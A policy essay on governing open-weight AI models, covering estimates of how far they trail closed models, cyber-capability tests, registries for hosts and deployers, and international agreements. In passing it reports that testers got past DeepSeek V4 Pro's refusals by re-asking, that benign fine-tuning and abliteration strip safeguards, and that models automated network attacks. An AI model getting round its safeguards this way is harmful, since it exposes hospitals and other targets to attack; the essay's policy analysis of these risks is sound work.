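The leading open-weight developers don't seem to have put strong safeguards in place, at least against the use of their models for hacking. DeepSeek's V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. AISI concluded in July that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

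### How far behind open models are

If a safeguard can't be relied on after publication, much depends on how soon outsiders can publish models as capable as the members' own. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated the lag at about three months.

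AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months in cyber abilities, the only area it tested, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other Chinese model in the study, was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network.

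A stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, followed within weeks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the same network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger mainly to small and badly protected organisations. Given 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of them.

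More recent estimates differ. In October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. For general ability, the Hugging Face report summarised by 凤凰网 gives two to five months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days open models take to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

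The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. In May CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's results implied about two. DeepSeek had chosen which results to report, while CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that weren't public. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* similarly suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests might overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts that may not get the best performance from them.

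Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons and gets a lag of 4.4 months. Closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months by its estimate, so at any moment they can handle tasks about

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long.

Mozilla also estimates that open models' horizons double faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. I would not rely on that projection, because the trends are based on few models and some of the autumn evidence suggests a widening gap.

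China and the United States are home to most of the leading open-weight developers, and the strongest models are Chinese.

| Developer | Country | Notable open-weight model | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days behind closed models in Raschka's count |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu | China | GLM-5.3 | Best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October |
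| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-27B | Its Qwen family has the most derivatives |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Pro | About eight months behind in CAISI's tests in May |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | 177 days behind in Raschka's count |
| Thinking Machines Lab | United States | Inkling | 952 billion parameters |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 561 billion parameters |

An American law could require the last three to join an SRO if they met its threshold, but not the first four, which can publish weights from China regardless of what American members agree among themselves.

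### A dangerous capability on 1 January

Suppose the SRO's members first reach a dangerous capability on 1 January. If outsiders lag by four months, they publish weights with the same capability on about 1 May, 120 days later. If the SRO spends 30 days reviewing the members' model before release, the review takes up a quarter of that time.

The answer depends heavily on the estimate of the lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the longest lag in the table, a November forecast that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

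| Estimate | Lag | Capability in published weights | Share taken by a 30-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 凤凰网, on Hugging Face's report | 2 to 5 months | 1 March to 1 June | 51 to 20 per cent |
| Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 4 April | 32 per cent |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | 1 May | 25 per cent |
| AISI, cyber only | 4 to 7 months | 1 May to 1 August | 25 to 14 per cent |
| Epoch AI, cyber only | 6 to 7 months | 1 July to 1 August | 17 to 14 per cent |
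| CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 1 September | 12 per cent |
| Tom's Hardware, forecast | Up to 9 months | By 1 October | 11 per cent or more |

Apart from the forecast in Tom's Hardware, these lags are for capabilities that open models have already matched. AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict when open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release would be February or early March, which is before that jump.

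The example also assumes that outsiders make progress on their own. Some may instead train on the answers of members' released models, a practice called distillation. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. But if they do depend on it, they can't start distilling a model until a member releases it, so a review that delays the release also delays them.

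Let *d* be the share of the review period that outsiders also lose. The number of days between the members' release and the outsiders' publication is then

120 − 30 + 30*d*.

If outsiders work independently, *d* is 0, the gap is 90 days, and the dangerous weights appear on 1 May. If they can't begin without the members' model, *d* is 1, the gap stays at 120 days, and the weights appear on 31 May. If *d* is 0.5, the weights appear in mid-May.

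The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on hacking. The public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a developer would get few good training examples from them. Members could lengthen the lag further by making distillation harder, as Anthropic has tried to do. Tighter controls on chips may have a similar effect, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to chips.

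A delay that slows the members' research is a bigger problem than a review before release. During an ordinary review, a developer can keep building its next model, so it loses the 30 days only once. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors could add up. If a member produced two such models a year and lost 60 days each time, it would fall 120 days behind its old schedule within a year, which would erase the four-month lead unless the outsiders slowed down too.

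Amodei accepts this limit. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes him as saying that projects under the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. An SRO could have trouble getting its members to accept a longer review, since somebody can always say that the lead is too small.

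### What defenders can do in four months

The time before dangerous weights appear is valuable if people use it to prepare. AISI describes this lag as a window in which cyber defenders with access to the best closed models can act first. If the SRO let trusted defenders use the model from 1 January, instead of making them wait with everyone else for the review to end, they would have 120 days to prepare rather than 90.

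Finding a flaw early doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If defenders used their four months to publish hundreds of fixes but took weeks to deliver them, attackers with an open model could use the published fixes to locate flaws that users hadn't yet patched.

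Hospitals and other organisations with small technical teams may be slower still. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Attackers can also afford repeated failures. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one attempt to attack its simulated network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model is much less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money.

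### A member's decision to publish

An SRO's only good opportunity to stop a member's model from spreading is before the member publishes the weights. The SRO should probably set stricter requirements for an open release than a closed one, because nobody can withdraw published weights if the tests missed something.

One sensible requirement would be to test a model after modifying it as an attacker might. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its "High" threshold, and at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI used these findings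 in deciding to publish. An SRO's own staff could repeat such a test, since a developer that wants to publish has little reason to try its hardest.

Refusing permission to publish a model's weights achieves little if people can download an equally dangerous model elsewhere. In Raschka's count, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 84 days closer to the frontier than Ergo. If Amazon had needed the SRO's permission to publish Ergo, a refusal based on Ergo's general ability would have kept very little from attackers, though Ergo might still have been unusually good at something specific. Refusal would do much more good if a member wanted to publish a model at the frontier, because it could preserve the whole lag between the frontier and open models.

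Testers can sometimes examine an outsider's model before its weights are published. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their results on 23 July, which gave defenders up to four days' warning. Neither agency could make Moonshot wait, and an American SRO couldn't either. Thomas thinks open-weight developers have no incentive to comply with American rules, so he would put the responsibility on the companies that deploy their models in the United States.

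## What rules on hosts, deployers and foreign developers could cover

The developer of a Chinese open-weight model may never respond to the US government, but US rules could still reach the cloud company that hosts the model and the bank that runs it, because both have staff and money in the United States.

### A registry of cleared models

Thomas proposes that the law forbid cloud hosts, resellers and deployers from providing access to a closed foreign model until the SRO has certified the version they offer in the United States. A foreign developer that wanted American business customers would then have a reason to submit its model, but it would get no vote or board seat. Thomas says foreign nationals couldn't get the security clearances that sensitive tests require, and that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing.

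The supervisor would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a registry of those it cleared, so that a hundred companies didn't each have to pay for the same tests.

Suppose a hospital chain wants to use the Chinese model GLM-5.3 to summarise patients' notes. If the model is on the registry, the chain can start once it declares, under penalty, that it hasn't retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or increase its dangerous capabilities. If the model isn't on the registry, the chain can't use it. If the model has failed its tests, somebody can propose a remedy and pay for a second round of testing.

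The remedy might be a filter that blocks questions about viruses. Because the filter is separate from the weights, the supervisor would have to clear the model and the filter together, and the hospital would have to declare that it was using both. Clearance could also depend on the use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes release tiers for open-weight models, based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the context. The supervisor could similarly clear a model for summarising notes but not for running unattended on a hospital's network.

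Thomas doesn't say where the public money for these tests would come from. His levy on computing power would pay for the SRO, but the registry belongs to the supervisor, and CAISI has only $10 million a year. Congress could let the supervisor take a share of the levy. A 0.5 per cent levy on $40 billion of computing spending would raise $200 million, just enough to pay for the 200 engineers in the earlier example.

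A company that runs models in its own data centre buys no computing from a provider, so Meta could avoid much of the levy unless the law also counted computing that companies supply to themselves. Paying the levy wouldn't make anyone's model safer, but the supervisor could see from the accounts which customers were using a lot of AI computing.

### Whether a retrained copy is the registered model

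The simplest rule would clear only the exact files that the supervisor tested. An examiner could check in minutes whether a file matches by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one number in the weights changes. But the rule would exclude a model that a company had compressed to fit its machines or retrained to answer customers' questions, and retraining is a large part of why businesses want open models.

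Thomas's declaration lets companies make such changes without a new test, but a company can damage the safeguards without meaning to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) retrained a small Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a harmless set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it fully complied with rose from 0.3 to about 16 per cent. The hospital chain could honestly swear that it had not set out to weaken the safeguards and still be running a model that the supervisor would have rejected.

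Testing every retrained copy of a model would cost far too much. People publish about 73,000 new versions of Alibaba's Qwen models a year, and testing those alone would cost $730 million at a hypothetical price of $10,000 per test.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use a compute threshold instead. A company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Training a trillion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of dangerous text, the amount used in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, would take

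6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (3 × 10⁸) = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP,

which is less than a thousandth of the threshold. The European rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it would miss most retraining that removes safeguards.

A short standard test after any retraining would probably work better. Whoever retrained the model would run the test, keep the results and ask for a full test if the model had become noticeably better at helping with something dangerous or less likely to refuse. If they published the new version, companies that downloaded it could rely on the same results. The supervisor would have to repeat a random sample of these tests with secret questions, because a company could otherwise train its model to pass the public ones.

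### Six routes to a model

How much the scheme could cover depends on where the model runs.

| Route | Who the law can bind | How a breach might come to light | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member's own service | The member | Examiners, outside testers and employees | Whatever the tests miss |
| A foreign closed model sold through an American cloud | The cloud company, resellers and business customers | The cloud company's catalogue shows what it sells | Use of the same model through the developer's foreign website |
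| Open weights on an American cloud | The cloud company if it offers the model, otherwise the customer renting the machines | The catalogue, or an inspection of the customer | Altered copies on rented machines |
| Open weights on a company's own machines | The company | Audits, business partners and employees | Copies nobody declares, and honest mistakes about safeguards |
| Open weights on a private computer | The owner, but only on paper | Usually an investigation after a crime | Almost all use |
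| Open weights on a foreign host | American business customers, and perhaps hosts that need American chips | Payments, company records and network traffic | Individuals, and attackers outside the United States |

A cloud company that offers a model by name knows which model it is running. One that only rents out machines may see little more than how many chips the customer uses and how much data goes in and out. It could search customers' disks for the fingerprints of banned models, but a customer could defeat the search by encrypting the files or altering the weights slightly. The duty to check the registry would therefore suit companies that offer models as a service. For rented machines, it would make more sense to put the duty on the customer and require the cloud company to cut off anyone the supervisor had caught.

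A company's own machines are harder to inspect, but a large business has auditors, insurers and employees who might report it, and it has a lot to lose from a false declaration. Someone running a model at home faces none of these constraints. Enforcing a ban on private use would require very intrusive searches, and the ban would face much stronger free speech objections than a rule for businesses. Thomas concedes that no blocking technique will stop a determined user from accessing a foreign model.

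The American government has some influence over foreign hosts because many of them want American chips. On 15 November the Commerce Department released a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). A further condition could bar data centres with those chips from offering unregistered models. That would extend export controls to a new purpose, and it wouldn't affect hosts that used Chinese chips.

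### How much of the use and the risk

Thomas accepts that his rules would cover businesses better than individuals, but argues, without giving figures, that business use "accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk".

Available data suggest he may be wrong about volume, at least for some services. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues found that more than 70 per cent of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were unrelated to work. The study left out business plans and the models that companies build into their own products, so it doesn't settle the overall share of non-work messages.

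Estimates of how much open-weight models are used depend heavily on whose use is measured. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that open models accounted for 11 per cent of American companies' use of language models, down from 19 per cent a year earlier. A study published the same month by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, found that open-weight models processed about a third of the text on OpenRouter. More than half of that text was role-play, which is unlikely to be mostly corporate work.

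Neither source counts models that people run on their own computers. There may be many of these, because very large models make up so few of the downloads from Hugging Face. But download figures don't measure use, since a downloaded model may be run many times or not at all.

Even if Thomas is right about volume, a rule that covers most use may cover little of the deliberate misuse. Suppose businesses account for 9 million of every 10 million sessions with open models, and one business session in a million helps with an attack, compared with one private session in 10,000. These rates are invented. The expected number of harmful sessions is

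9,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 9 among businesses, and
1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 among private users.

A rule that perfectly controlled business use would cover 90 per cent of sessions but only about 8 per cent of the harmful ones. Someone planning an attack would also have good reason to avoid a registered host.

Thomas's claim about risk is more convincing for accidents. A model that reads a bank's email, changes its records and makes payments can do a lot of damage if it misbehaves or an outsider tricks it. A model on a hobbyist's computer usually has access to much less. Rules for deployers could therefore prevent many accidents inside companies while doing little to stop a terrorist from using a downloaded model.

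### Trading software with no firm to register

Financial regulators have faced a similar problem since people began publishing trading software on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together. The software consists of smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions automatically. A smart contract can let strangers trade without a broker or exchange, so there may be no firm for the SEC to register or FINRA to expel.

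The clearest test of how far the law reaches such software involved money laundering. Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts launched in 2019, pools cryptocurrency deposits and lets each depositor withdraw the same amount to a new address, which makes the money hard to trace. Its developers gave up the power to change the main contracts in 2020. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and listed the addresses of the contracts themselves.

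Six users sued, and the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The Treasury could block the property of foreign persons, but the court held that the unchangeable contracts weren't property, because nobody could own them, control them or keep others from using them. It left Congress to fill any gap in the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

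The sanctions on Tornado Cash greatly reduced its use while they lasted, even though its smart contracts never stopped working. GitHub took down the code, and Circle, which issues a widely used digital dollar, froze funds at the listed addresses. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, found that inflows to Tornado Cash fell by 68 per cent in the first 30 days.

Authorities have had more lasting success against people and websites. In 2018 the SEC charged Zachary Coburn, founder of the trading platform EtherDelta, with running an unregistered exchange, and he paid about $388,000 to settle. In 2023 a federal court ordered Ooki DAO, a trading platform governed by its token holders' votes, to pay $643,542 and shut its website. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on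 charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

Those cases support Thomas's decision to regulate hosts and deployers, because most people use software through a convenient website. But AI is harder to control in two ways. Using Tornado Cash leaves a record on a public ledger, even if it is hard to interpret, while running a model at home leaves no public record. A thief who has laundered cryptocurrency also usually wants to convert it to ordinary money through an exchange, which has to identify its customers, while someone who has used a model to write an attack program already has what they wanted.

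### Countries that accept one another's tests

Google suggests that other governments agree to accept the results of its proposed body, so that a model the body had verified "would be automatically verified in reciprocal jurisdictions". Thomas describes the plan more broadly, as one in which every country tests its own companies' models and recognises other countries' approvals. Google mentions reciprocity but describes the benefit only for models that have passed the American tests.

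Mutual recognition would save developers from repeating the same tests in each participating country. It would also spread the tests' built-in assumptions about what counts as a problem. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem, and countries that accepted the test results would also be adopting that definition.

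A country may also be tempted to go easy on its own companies. If developers could pick where to take the tests, the problem would be worse. With ten countries that each independently caught a dangerous model 95 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one would let it through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

Thomas's version reduces this by assigning each model to its developer's home country, although a developer could move its headquarters. Governments would still need to inspect one another's testing before relying on it. The British and American testing units' joint work on Kimi K3 is a more realistic start than automatic approval. Congress seems very unlikely to accept a Chinese certificate for a Chinese model.

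Sam Altman has proposed a stronger arrangement, an American-led forum that would certify countries as well as companies. According to Axios, it would use access to frontier models and markets to get them to comply. That pressure would matter a great deal to a country that depends on American models, but less to one content with open models a few months behind the frontier.

Hassabis writes that his framework "could apply" to frontier models from any country, open or closed, while all other models would be exempt. An open model a few months behind the frontier could therefore be dangerous but exempt. In July he warned in an interview with Axios that grave biological and nuclear capabilities could be in open models "beyond any government's control" within 18 months. If he is right, the most important decisions will be about models no longer at the frontier.

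His plan to put open-source representatives on the board would help in a different way, because they could object when closed-model companies favoured a test that only closed models could pass, and they would know how people modify published weights. But he doesn't say who would choose them. A representative from Meta, a university researcher and the head of a small company that retrains other people's models would have quite different interests, and none of them could commit Moonshot or DeepSeek to anything.

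### Europe's partial exemption

The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign developers that put models on the EU market, and most of them must appoint a representative there. A developer of an open model doesn't have to appoint one if the licence is free and open and the weights and basic information about the model are public. Under the same conditions, it doesn't have to prepare the technical documents that the Act otherwise requires for officials and for companies building on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

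The exemption doesn't apply to a model with systemic risk, so an open model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP normally comes with the full set of duties. An efficient model can be well below that. DeepSeek's V3, published in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities justify it. It can also fine a foreign developer, but collecting the money may be difficult if the developer has no business in Europe. An order to withdraw the model wouldn't remove existing copies.

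Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes Europe from the distribution and use of its model, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in Europe takes on the developer's duties. This is close to Thomas's approach, except that the company has to meet the duties itself instead of looking the model up in a public registry.

### China and the Paris declaration

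Only the Chinese government can make a Chinese developer wait before it publishes weights. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

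Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. At the regional summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

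China also has political reasons to keep publishing models. Xi has urged other countries to use open-source AI and has proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). An American ban on hosting unregistered models wouldn't apply to such a platform. But criminals could use a dangerous Chinese model to attack Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones. If American testers found a dangerous capability in the days between a model's launch and the publication of its weights, they could use the incident channel to warn officials with the power to order a delay.

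Ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, France hosted talks that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated the next day, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits one of the companies, Japan's Sakana AI.

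The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. That could support mutual recognition later, since a government needs to know what a foreign test covered before accepting it. But Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews (2026).

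The commitments on open weights are weak. Developers "acknowledge the risk" that people will remove safeguards, including by abliteration, a technique that finds and suppresses the pattern inside a model associated with refusing requests. They also acknowledge the benefits of open models, but don't promise to take any specific steps before publishing one. They do commit to being able to shut down model operations "within their control", which excludes every copy run by others.

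*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States did not sign the declaration, although Bessent took part in the talks, and that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing from both lists of signatories. The declaration therefore has no commitment from the developers of the strongest open-weight models or from the Chinese government, which could restrain them. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

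Hugging Face's signature may be the most useful for open models, because so many people download weights from its site. The company could refuse to host versions whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, which would make them harder, but not impossible, to find. The declaration doesn't require this.
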